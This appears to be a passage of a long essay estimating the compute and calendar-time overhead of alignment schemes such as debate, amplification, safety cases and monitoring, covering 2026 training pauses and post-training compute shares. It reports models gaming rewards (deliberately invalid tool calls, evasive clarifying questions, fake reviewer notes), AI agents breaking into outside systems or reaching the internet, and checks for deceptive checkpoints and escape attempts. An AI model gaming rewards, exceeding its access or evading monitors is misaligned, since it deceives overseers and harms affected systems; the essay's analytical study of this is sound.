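A less reliable check can make the overhead look smaller. Suppose one checkpoint in ten is deceptive, and the check catches 90 percent of the deceptive ones and passes 95 percent of the others. It then passes 86.5 percent of all checkpoints, and 1.2 percent of those that pass are deceptive. If training against the check lowers its detection rate to 20 percent, 93.5 percent of checkpoints pass and 8.6 percent of those are deceptive. The multiplier for repeated training falls from 1.16 to 1.07, but a model that passes is about seven times as likely to be deceptive.

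### Requiring evidence before training continues

Developers could also have to justify a run before using compute on it. Safety-critical industries use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends the idea to training and proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

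The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers look for its cause by removing parts of the training setup or sampling the model's behaviour again.

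Such a review mainly takes staff time and adds delay, but it could save compute by finding, before training begins, faults that would persist through retries. In the earlier example, where 10 percent of stretches fail at first and only 10 percent of retries pass, the multiplier is 2. If reviewers found and fixed half of the faults in advance, the multiplier would fall to 1.5. OpenAI has not published evidence that its reviews find that many.

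OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. It says these requirements slow model releases but does not say by how much. thezvi thinks the September guidelines are a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count any attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. That rule would catch more problems early and lead to more interruptions.

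OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. They say companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026). The criteria for the first level would focus on whether developers can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. If this difficulty lowered the chance of passing each check from 90 to 50 percent, the multiplier for repeated training would rise from 1.11 to 2, even when developers return to the last good checkpoint. The overhead could therefore grow with capability even if each inspection took no more compute than before.

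## Steps that must run in sequence and the delay they cause

A step that needs the result of an earlier step cannot start until that step finishes, however many chips the developer has. Because of this serial dependence, a check that uses almost no compute can still hold up a training run while the developer waits for the result.

### Elapsed time in rounds

Many alignment schemes work in rounds. The current model helps generate training data, the developer trains on the data and checks the new model, and people give feedback for the next round. If each step waits for the one before it, then

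elapsed time = rounds × (generation + training + checking + human feedback).

The table uses invented numbers for a scheme with ten rounds. More chips shorten generation and training, but checking still takes a day because that is how long the longest test runs.

| Step | Days | Days with twice as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2 | 1 |
| Training | 4 | 2 |
| Checking | 1 | 1 |
| Human feedback | 3 | 3 |
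| One round | 10 | 7 |
| Ten rounds | 100 | 70 |

Doubling the hardware saves 30 days instead of 50, and no amount of hardware could bring the total below 40 days.

Suppose the baseline does the same generation and training without stopping. It takes 60 days on the original chips, so the scheme's elapsed-time multiplier is 1.67. With twice as many chips, the baseline takes 30 days and the scheme takes 70, so the multiplier rises to 2.33. The compute multiplier is close to 1 in both cases. Stops therefore cause a larger relative delay for developers with more hardware.

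A developer can save time by running fewer, longer rounds. Five rounds with twice as much generation and training in each would take 80 days on the original chips, but the model would learn from older helpers. The developer can also start the next round before the check has finished, which saves a day of waiting if the model passes. If it fails, the developer throws away a day of computation but loses no time compared with waiting. Human feedback is harder to overlap in this way when it determines what the next round trains on.

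### Distillation in rounds or without a break

In the discrete form of amplification, the developer freezes the model, uses it to generate a full set of targets, trains a new model on them, and repeats with the new model. If each round teaches one level of questions, the number of rounds grows in proportion to recursion depth.

The shuffling puzzle from the 2018 experiment has five levels. The decomposer can work out two or three repeats of a shuffle without the model's help, but for 32 to 63 repeats it needs a model that has learned the four lower levels. Training in discrete rounds would therefore take at least five rounds. At ten days per round, as in the table, five rounds would take 50 days, including 20 days of checks and feedback. Twenty levels would take 200 days, including 80 days of checks and feedback, even if the compute multiplier stayed the same.

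Christiano and colleagues instead trained the model continuously while a parallel worker generated the training targets. The model still learns the easier levels first, but it can start improving at a higher level before it is perfect at the one below.

Running generation and training simultaneously saves little time on a fixed number of chips, because the two share the chips. Most of the saving comes from removing the stops, which would cut the ten-round example from 100 days to 60.

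The main risk is instability. In a discrete round, the targets stay the same while the model learns them. In continuous training, a mistake can enter new targets soon after the model learns it, and training on those targets reinforces it. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues made the targets with a slowly updated copy of the model, whose weights were an average over roughly the last 1,000 batches. This method is called Polyak averaging. In its usual form, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model after each batch:

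copy ← 0.999 × copy + 0.001 × current model

Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning. A rough calculation also suggests that the delay is small with five levels. An improvement at the lowest level has to pass through the averaged copy four times to reach the top. At about 1,000 batches each time, the total lag is about 4,000 batches, or 2 to 4 percent of a run of 100,000 to 200,000 batches. With twenty levels the lag would be about 19,000 batches, so this delay also grows with depth.

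Continuous training also removes a natural point to inspect the model. A developer can save a checkpoint and inspect it while training continues, but if the inspection takes three days, the model will have trained for three more days before the result is known. If the checkpoint fails, the developer has to discard that work. An untrustworthy model will also have helped make its own targets for those three days, which matters more for a scheme whose safety depends on trustworthy helpers.

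As a compromise, the developer can let only approved copies produce training targets, and continue training with the last approved copy while inspecting a newer one. This saves time only while the model can still learn from the older copy. Otherwise, training has to wait for the next approval, as it would in discrete training. Christiano and colleagues tested only the continuous form, so their experiment does not show how discrete training would affect stability or training time.

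### Delays within a single example

A person using amplification may not know the second subquestion until the model has answered the first. This happens in the shortest-path puzzle, so its two model calls must run in sequence. Wildcard search also needs two calls, but they can run at the same time. If each call takes 10 seconds, the model calls take 20 seconds in the shortest-path puzzle and 10 seconds in wildcard search.

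Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in letting the copies work one after another, since many tasks are hard to divide among people working at the same time. This makes amplification possible for more tasks, but each target takes longer to produce.

Targets that take a long time to produce don't have to slow training if the developer produces enough of them at once. The number in progress has to equal the number needed per second times the seconds each one takes to produce. A model that trains on ten new targets per second needs 100 in progress if each takes 10 seconds, and 200 if each takes 20. The training chips stay busy in both cases, but the slower targets come from a slightly older version of the model.

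Debate has the same kind of delay because each side has to read the other's statement before replying. If a debater writes 2,000 tokens of private reasoning and a 500-token statement at 50 tokens per second, each turn takes 50 seconds. Three rounds then take 150 seconds if both sides speak at once and 300 if they take turns. Twenty simultaneous rounds take about 17 minutes. Three simultaneous rounds take three times as long as a single answer but use 6.8 times as much compute, because the two debaters work in parallel.

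Long agent tasks cause a different problem, because rollouts that start together do not finish together. One attempt at a programming task may install software or use many tools while another finishes quickly. The conference organiser AI Engineer, describing how the coding company Cursor trains its models, notes that a naive schedule leaves computing capacity idle because of these differences. Cursor reduces this idle capacity by balancing the work across its processes.

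Waiting for the slowest rollout in a batch can leave most rollout slots idle. If 99 percent of rollouts take 10 minutes and the rest take two hours, the average is about 11 minutes, but a batch of 512 has a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one two-hour rollout. If the developer waits for the whole batch, nearly every batch takes two hours, and the rollout slots are in use only 9 percent of the time. Extra chips barely help, because the slow rollout has to produce its actions in order. Cutting it off would save time, but the model would learn less from the longest tasks.

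### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the training chips wait for a full batch of rollouts, and the chips that generate rollouts wait for the updated model. Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes both waits. One group of chips keeps generating rollouts with the newest weights it has, while another trains on whichever rollouts have finished.

The disadvantage is that a rollout comes from an outdated model by the time training uses it. Its age, counted in updates to the model, is roughly

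(rollout time + scoring time) / time between updates.

With an update every ten minutes, a two-hour rollout is 12 updates old when it finishes.

A rollout's age matters because training uses the older model's behaviour to estimate how the current model should change. Developers can correct for the difference by comparing how likely each model was to produce the rollout, but small differences per token multiply over a long rollout. If the current model were 0.1 percent more likely to choose each token, it would be about 22,000 times as likely to produce a rollout of 10,000 tokens. Corrections of that size make training erratic, so developers need to keep the two models similar.

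Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 in this way. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor's main strategy for keeping training stable was to limit how outdated the rollouts became. After every training step, Cursor sent the new weights to the chips generating rollouts. It sent only the changes, which came to a few gigabytes, while a full copy at one byte per parameter would be about a terabyte. The chips could switch to the new weights partway through a rollout, so the rollout's later tokens came from a newer model.

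Two copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently if their software does the arithmetic in different ways. In Cursor's runs, a fast approximation in one part of the calculation made training break down after about a hundred steps. Composer 2 also activates different groups of parameters for different tokens, and small numerical differences can change which groups it activates. Cursor therefore recorded which groups were activated during generation and mostly reused them in training.

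The *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that asynchronous training can work with long rollouts and a very large model, but it does not include a timed comparison with synchronous training. Cursor could use slower, more precise arithmetic in the backward pass because that pass was not a bottleneck for the whole system. Speeding up only the backward pass would therefore have saved little time.

Alignment schemes make the age limit harder to meet. If the model is updated every 10 minutes and a judge needs 40 minutes after a two-hour rollout, the rollout is 16 updates old instead of 12. To keep the age to 12 updates, the developer has to leave more than 13 minutes between updates. The same number of updates then takes a third longer, though larger batches may let the developer make fewer. Doing part of the judging during the rollout, as SeekJudge does, reduces this delay.

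Changing the weights during a rollout makes the rollout harder to inspect, because several versions of the model may have written parts of it. An investigator who finds a bad action has to know which version produced it. Asynchronous training also cannot remove the dependence between levels of a recursive scheme.

### A five-hour update cycle

Cursor takes about five hours to complete a round of training with feedback from real users, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current model and turns their responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it if the results are good.

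Short cycles keep the training data close to what the current model would produce. User feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training harder and the model more likely to take a behaviour past the point where it helps.

At five hours per cycle, a developer could complete 144 updates in 30 days. Most users currently respond to a suggested edit within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours before anyone looks at the result. If feedback took four hours instead of one and the other steps stayed the same, each cycle would take eight hours, and the developer could complete only 90 updates in 30 days.

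The five-hour cycle includes automated tests but no long human review. Adding a three-day review would lengthen each cycle to 77 hours, about 15 times as long. If only every twentieth update were reviewed, twenty updates would take 172 hours instead of 100, but 19 of every 20 versions would reach users without that review.

Two problems at Cursor show why such a gap matters. The company had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor's monitoring revealed the second problem before the model had largely stopped editing. The company corrected the rewards in both cases, but in a fast cycle a model can exploit a flaw many times before anyone understands it.

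### The training pauses of 2026

Several pauses in 2026 show how much calendar time developers can lose when they stop training to fix a problem. Security incidents caused the summer and September pauses. None of the 2026 pauses resulted from amplification, debate or a similar scheme.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

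The delay was longer than two weeks for some projects. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Other projects resumed earlier because OpenAI reviewed each one separately and gave priority to safety and alignment work.

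*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside tests. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks. Anthropic used the time to build a classifier that detects attempts to escape. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review and others a better classifier.

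OpenAI again paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after one of its research models reached the internet in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that the company then had to fix.

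A two-week pause in a run planned for 100 days raises the elapsed-time multiplier to 1.14 without adding training FLOP. The 2026 pauses are evidence of how long it can take to investigate and repair a serious problem, though the repairs mostly concerned security rather than the training method. They do not show how often an alignment scheme would cause such a problem.

An earlier case at Anthropic is closer to a failed alignment check. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after finding signs that the model was exploiting its rewards. The model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the problem and changed the environments so that the model would not relearn the behaviour. Three days would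 add 5 percent to a 60-day run, not counting the time to find and fix the cause.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. The freeze applied to changes rather than to training, so the month is not a measure of lost training time.

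Anthropic has since delayed training without an incident prompting it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve security and alignment first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay.

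Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If each model must help build the next, four consecutive waits would add 56 days at 14 days each, or 360 days at 90 days each. The delay would be shorter if older models could do useful work during the waits.

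## Human judgment as a limit on training speed

In the ten-round example, human feedback took three days of every round however many chips the developer had. More judges would have shortened it. If they share the work evenly, the time it takes is

days = judgments × minutes each / (judges × working minutes a day).

Suppose a training run needs 20,000 judgments, and the developer has 50 judges who each work 6 hours a day. Together they work 18,000 minutes a day, so the judging takes about 33 working days if each judgment takes 30 minutes, and less than 6 if each takes 5 minutes.

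Hubinger thinks debate might be a fairly competitive way to train because it is a form of self-play, which has worked well in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. But debates need human judges, who can judge far fewer debates than a program can score games. Debate would have to teach the model much more per example, or developers would have to train a reward model on the judges' verdicts. Without either, a million verdicts at 5 minutes each would take 50 judges 278 working days. At 30 minutes each, they would take more than six years.

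Some schemes need far fewer human judgments. The 2018 amplification experiment used 6,000 to 24,000 decomposer queries, which the same team could have answered in at most 40 working days at 30 minutes per query. The doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs only a constant number of human judgments per problem.

### The labor behind published results

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. They compared these debates with "consultancies", in which the judge talked with a single human adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4, but debaters wrote more in each round, so the judge had only about a tenth less to read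 in a debate.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models as debaters, so judges no longer had to wait for human debaters to write. In the most recent of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, members of the public judged claims about subjects such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. The table compares these projects with two that used human feedback without debate.

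| Project | People | Judgments | Time or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19, as judges and debaters | 413 sessions | February to August 2023 |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 judges, selected from 30 | 6,476, of which 953 in the final test | Four weeks for the final test |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 507, from about 690 recruits | 507 | £10.40 to £19.63 an hour |
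| Ziegler and colleagues | Contractors | About 100,000 random story continuations | 13 to 44 minutes to find one failure |
| Wu and colleagues | Contractors | Comparisons of summaries | About 15 minutes per small task |

In the final test by Khan and colleagues, each judge averaged slightly more than two judgments per working day. At that pace, 50 judges would need 176 working days to make 20,000 judgments. But each judge received only 47 questions over the four weeks, so a full-time team would probably be much faster.

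The final test also accounted for only 15 percent of the judgments in that project. Another 2,362 came from five weeks of refining the procedure. A developer would similarly have to use some judgments to train and select judges before collecting any for the model.

Discarded judgments also add to the total time. The 2026 experiment kept 507 of about 690 responses. The researchers removed some because people failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and others to balance the groups. A developer who discarded the same share would need about 27,000 judgments to keep 20,000. At 30 minutes each, collecting them would take 45 working days instead of 33.

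When members of the public can do the judging, pay is a smaller obstacle than time. People who read one debate and gave a verdict on it earned an average of £16.93 an hour. At that rate, 20,000 judgments would cost about £169,000 if each took 30 minutes and about £28,000 if each took 5 minutes.

### Whether more time improves a judgment

The debates in the 2026 experiment contained at most 600 words, which take about three minutes to read at 200 words a minute. A person could therefore realistically judge a short debate in five minutes, but may not judge it well. Reading a debate in that experiment raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while people who talked with a single adviser ended slightly less accurate than they began.

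Michael and colleagues put a price on the judge's time by scoring each verdict as

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t.

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who guesses at once with 50 percent confidence scores −1. A judge who is 90 percent sure gains from another round if it raises their confidence to 92 percent. Judges of debates between people averaged −0.89. Judges averaged between −1.16 and −1.24 in debates between models and in both kinds of consultancy, so on average they would have scored higher by guessing at once with 50 percent confidence.

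Judges also ended debates too soon. In a third of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not answer the argument that had decided the case. Michael and colleagues suggest, but did not test, requiring one more round in these situations, which would lengthen only some judgments.

Other ways of spending more time on a judgment have not improved accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. A developer can therefore generate the debates in advance and let judges work through them without waiting. In the 2026 experiment, groups of people discussed a debate for 3 to 10 minutes after reading it, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Such a discussion would lengthen a 5-minute judgment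 to between 8 and 15 minutes.

More checking can do harm. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was usually but not always right, then gave them different kinds of help checking its answers. In one study, people researched the answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Half of them had a research guide written by the model, which gave no overall advantage.

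In another study, some people read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. The model was right about 75 percent of the time, so roughly three-quarters of the extra reading was for questions it had answered correctly. If the model were right 99 percent of the time, nearly all of the extra reading would be for such questions. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any such method with simply accepting the model's answer, which takes no time.

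A developer can also improve accuracy by using more judges or keeping only confident verdicts. The table applies results from the 2026 experiment to 20,000 verdicts, assuming 50 judges and 5 minutes per judgment.

| How the developer reaches a verdict | Judgments needed | Working days | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20,000 | 5.6 | 57.6% |
| Majority of three | 60,000 | 16.7 | 62.5% |
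| Three votes weighted by confidence | 60,000 | 16.7 | 65.3% |
| One judge, discarding verdicts with confidence below 85 out of 100 | 72,500 | 20.1 | 75.0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the last one includes people from the discussion groups, who were somewhat more accurate to begin with. The researchers also formed the groups of three afterwards from individual verdicts.

If three judges are each right 57.6 percent of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 61 percent of the time, close to the observed 62.5 percent. On the same assumption, reaching 90 percent accuracy would take about 70 judges per debate and 389 working days.

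Discarding unsure verdicts works much better when judges have verified evidence. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. Judges were at least 75 percent confident in 65 percent of cases, and they were right in 94 percent of those. To keep 20,000 judgments, a developer would need to collect about 31,000, which would take 8.5 working days at 5 minutes each. In both experiments, though, the discarded cases are probably the hard ones, where the model most needs feedback.

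### Training against a model of the judge

Training a reward model gets the most use out of each human judgment. If 20,000 verdicts are enough to train a model to judge a million debates, people supply only one verdict for every 50 debates it judges. This assumes that the model correctly predicts human verdicts on debates unlike those it learned from. As Elasky and colleagues note, human labels are expensive and often "offline", meaning developers collect them in advance, so they may not cover the arguments a better debater would make.

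Michael and colleagues therefore recommend that people keep judging new debates as the debaters improve. Collecting 2,000 new verdicts on each of ten occasions would raise the total from 20,000 to 40,000. At 30 minutes per verdict, judging time would rise from 33 to 67 working days. Each batch would take just over three days, and training would have to wait for it if the old judge model were no longer reliable.

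They also warn that the judge model may ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge. Its verdicts could then match the human ones very well without rewarding the debaters for arguing better.

With AI feedback, a model gives its own verdict instead of predicting a person's. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that, after a debate on claims about COVID-19, people were right 70.1 percent of the time and GPT-4o 69.8 percent. When GPT-4o was given a description of a particular person and judged from that person's point of view, its accuracy rose to between 77 and 79 percent. On this evidence, a developer could replace human judges on such claims without losing accuracy.

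*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate improved human verdicts more reliably than those of AI judges. Before seeing any debate, AI judges were right about 80 percent of the time and people about 48 percent. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Some models did learn from debates when researchers had first instructed them to hold particular beliefs, half of which were false. In that test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 percent.

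These results are compatible because an AI judge can be accurate by already knowing the answer. Using such a judge saves human time on questions it can already answer. But scalable alignment schemes need good verdicts on questions where the debaters know more than the judge, which requires the judge to learn from the debate. In the 2026 experiment, people learned from the debate, but several of the AI judges did not.

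### Reviewing only some decisions

Developers can also let a model make most decisions and have people make the rest. Hubinger suggests this for amplification, where the model could replace the person a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident.

Sending only the uncertain cases to people relies on the model being unsure whenever it might be wrong. Suppose a training run needs 200,000 decisions and people make the 10 percent about which the model is least sure. That is 20,000 judgments, or 33 working days at 30 minutes each. If the model is wrong in 2 percent of the other cases, 3,600 wrong labels enter training unreviewed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests an automated judge that defers when it is unsure, found such confident errors, including on examples designed to mislead through style. The paper concludes that no automated judge should make consequential decisions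 alone.

Random checks can show how common such errors are. If about 5 percent of the labels are wrong, checking 1,825 of them estimates the error rate to within about 1 percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. At 30 minutes per check, this takes three working days, whether the model made 200,000 decisions or 20 million. If the developer only needs the average error rate, human work therefore does not have to grow with the amount of training.

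Rare failures require many more checks. Ruling out a catastrophic error rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or 50 working days.

Random checks also assume that the reviewers are right. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong and reviewers are right 84 percent of the time, they will mark about 19 percent of the labels as wrong, though most of those labels will be correct. A developer who knows how often reviewers err can adjust the estimate, but measuring that error rate requires cases with known answers, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

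### Whether judgment becomes the bottleneck

Human judgment delays training only if it takes longer than the computation running alongside it. A 60-day training run contains about 43 working days, in which 50 judges working six hours a day can work 774,000 minutes. That allows about 39 minutes per judgment if the run needs 20,000 judgments, but less than a minute if it needs a million.

Harder tasks could push judgments past this limit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers having developers split alignment research into smaller questions for people to judge. Experts may still disagree about questions such as how relevant an experiment on a specially prepared model is to whether a new AI agent is scheming. Splitting the research helps as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole, but the paper calls it an open question how far this holds.

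If each verdict takes three experts two hours each, and only ten people are qualified, 500 verdicts take 50 working days. At the same rate, 20,000 verdicts would take about eight years, so the developer would have to train on far fewer verdicts or accept less qualified judges.

None of the debate experiments used specialists as judges, so they cannot show how many such experts developers could hire. Suitable non-experts can be hard to find too. Michael and colleagues point out that judges must not know the answer beforehand, but they learn about a subject as they work on it. In their experiment, each person could judge only one question per story. The judges' skill also varied widely. The better half were each right in at least 90 percent of human debates, but a developer who kept only that half would need twice as many recruits.

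Anthropic's April 2026 freeze on changes to its training environments suggests that expert review was already scarce in some places. The reviewers were checking environments rather than labelling training examples, so the freeze is only indirect evidence about the supply of expert judges.

However, assistance can greatly shorten a judgment. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues read sessions of about 1,000 words instead of stories of about 5,000, and their 84 percent accuracy in human debates was 8.5 points below the estimated maximum. OpenAI's book-summary project saved even more time by splitting the work into smaller tasks. Fifty people would need about 870 working days to make 20,000 judgments at 13 hours per whole book, but only about 17 at 15 minutes per smaller task.

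The demand for expert time could also grow faster than assistance reduces it. If each generation of tasks doubles the minutes per judgment and halves the number of qualified judges, the work takes four times as long. Assistance would have to cut the time per judgment to a quarter in every generation to keep the schedule unchanged. A one-time fifty-fold saving, like the one from splitting up books, would offset almost three generations of this growth.

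## How much of total training the extra cost applies to

Most alignment schemes don't change pretraining, so a scheme that multiplies post-training compute by five multiplies total training compute by less than five. The size of the total increase depends on how the developer divides compute between pretraining and post-training.

Let s be post-training's share of the baseline's total compute, and m the scheme's multiplier for post-training. Pretraining takes up the remaining 1 − s and does not change, while post-training grows from s to s × m. The total multiplier is

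(1 − s) + s × m = 1 + s(m − 1).

The table applies this formula to two multipliers from earlier calculations and to an invented scheme with a multiplier of 5.

| Change to post-training | m | s = 2% | s = 20% | s = 50% | s = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model of the policy's size that outputs one number | 1.25 | 1.005 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Invented scheme | 5 | 1.08 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
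| Three full rounds of debate instead of one answer | 10 | 1.18 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 |

Even if a scheme multiplies post-training compute by a constant factor m, its overall overhead grows as s rises, although the total multiplier never exceeds m. Christiano's goal of a 10 percent overhead allows a post-training multiplier of 6 when s is 2 percent, but only 1.2 when s is 50 percent. With s at 50 percent, even the simple reward model in the first row would add more than 10 percent overall.

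### The share since 2024

Most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that ratio, a scheme that multiplies post-training compute by 5 adds only 4 percent to total training compute. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

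Epoch AI illustrates the effect with rough figures for GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025. In this example, pretraining cost $200 million and post-training cost $2 million. With the new techniques, $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining. A scheme that multiplies post-training costs by 5 adds $8 million in both cases, but the total multiplier rises from 1.04 to 1.36 because the baseline is smaller. Post-training's share of the total can therefore rise even if spending on it stays the same. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5, focusing on post-training a smaller model and probably using less total training compute than for GPT-4.5.

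The share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning varied widely among early reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from May 2025, estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 percent of the compute used to pretrain its base model. That is a sixth of the combined total, so s was about 17 percent. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, reinforcement learning took less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01 percent. But both models had first learned from solutions written by other companies' reasoning models, so their low shares partly reflect reinforcement learning that those companies had already done.

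The share can also change quickly. OpenAI said it used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI is almost certain that this figure refers to reinforcement learning alone. If a developer started from DeepSeek-R1's ratio and increased reinforcement learning tenfold on the same base model, s would rise from 17 to 67 percent, and the total multiplier for the invented scheme would rise from 1.67 to 3.67.

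*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost, which makes s at least 9 percent. DeepSeek also argues that developers of open models generally put too little compute into post-training.

The highest figures come from the coding company Cursor. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) announced a model trained with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, Composer 1, on the same pretrained base. Post-training used more compute than pretraining had, so s was above 50 percent. If it was only slightly above, and nearly all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, then Composer 1 had used about 5 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The total multiplier for the invented scheme would then have risen from about 1.2 to 3 within a few months. Cursor says that 85 percent of the compute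 for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning.

| Model | Date | Post-training share | Total multiplier if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language models | Until about September 2024 | About 1% | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 17% | 1.67 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | Under 1% | Under 1.04 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | Under 0.01% | About 1 |
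| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 9% | Over 1.36 |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 50% | Over 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Up to 85% | Up to 4.4 |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning count only reinforcement learning, so they leave out other post-training.

Composer 2.5's 85 percent is an upper limit because it includes continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict text and code. Most alignment schemes would not change that stage. If it accounted for 25 of the 85 percentage points, s would be 60 percent and the total multiplier would be 3.4 instead of 4.4. Other developers' figures also depend on which stages count as post-training. DeepSeek started V3.2 from an earlier model and trained it on about 946 billion tokens before post-training. Counting that stage as post-training would raise the share.

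Cursor is also an unusual developer. It makes coding models, for which tests can supply the reward, and it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had already paid for the pretraining. A scheme that multiplied the compute for all of Cursor's own training by 5 would multiply the total compute behind the finished model, including Moonshot's, by only 4.4.

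That difference will disappear with Cursor's next model. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The share that Cursor counts as its own additional training would fall from 85 percent to 8.5 percent if that training stayed the same size, but would stay at 85 percent if it also grew tenfold. Composer 2.5 is therefore weak evidence about what developers of large general models do.

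### How much of post-training a scheme covers

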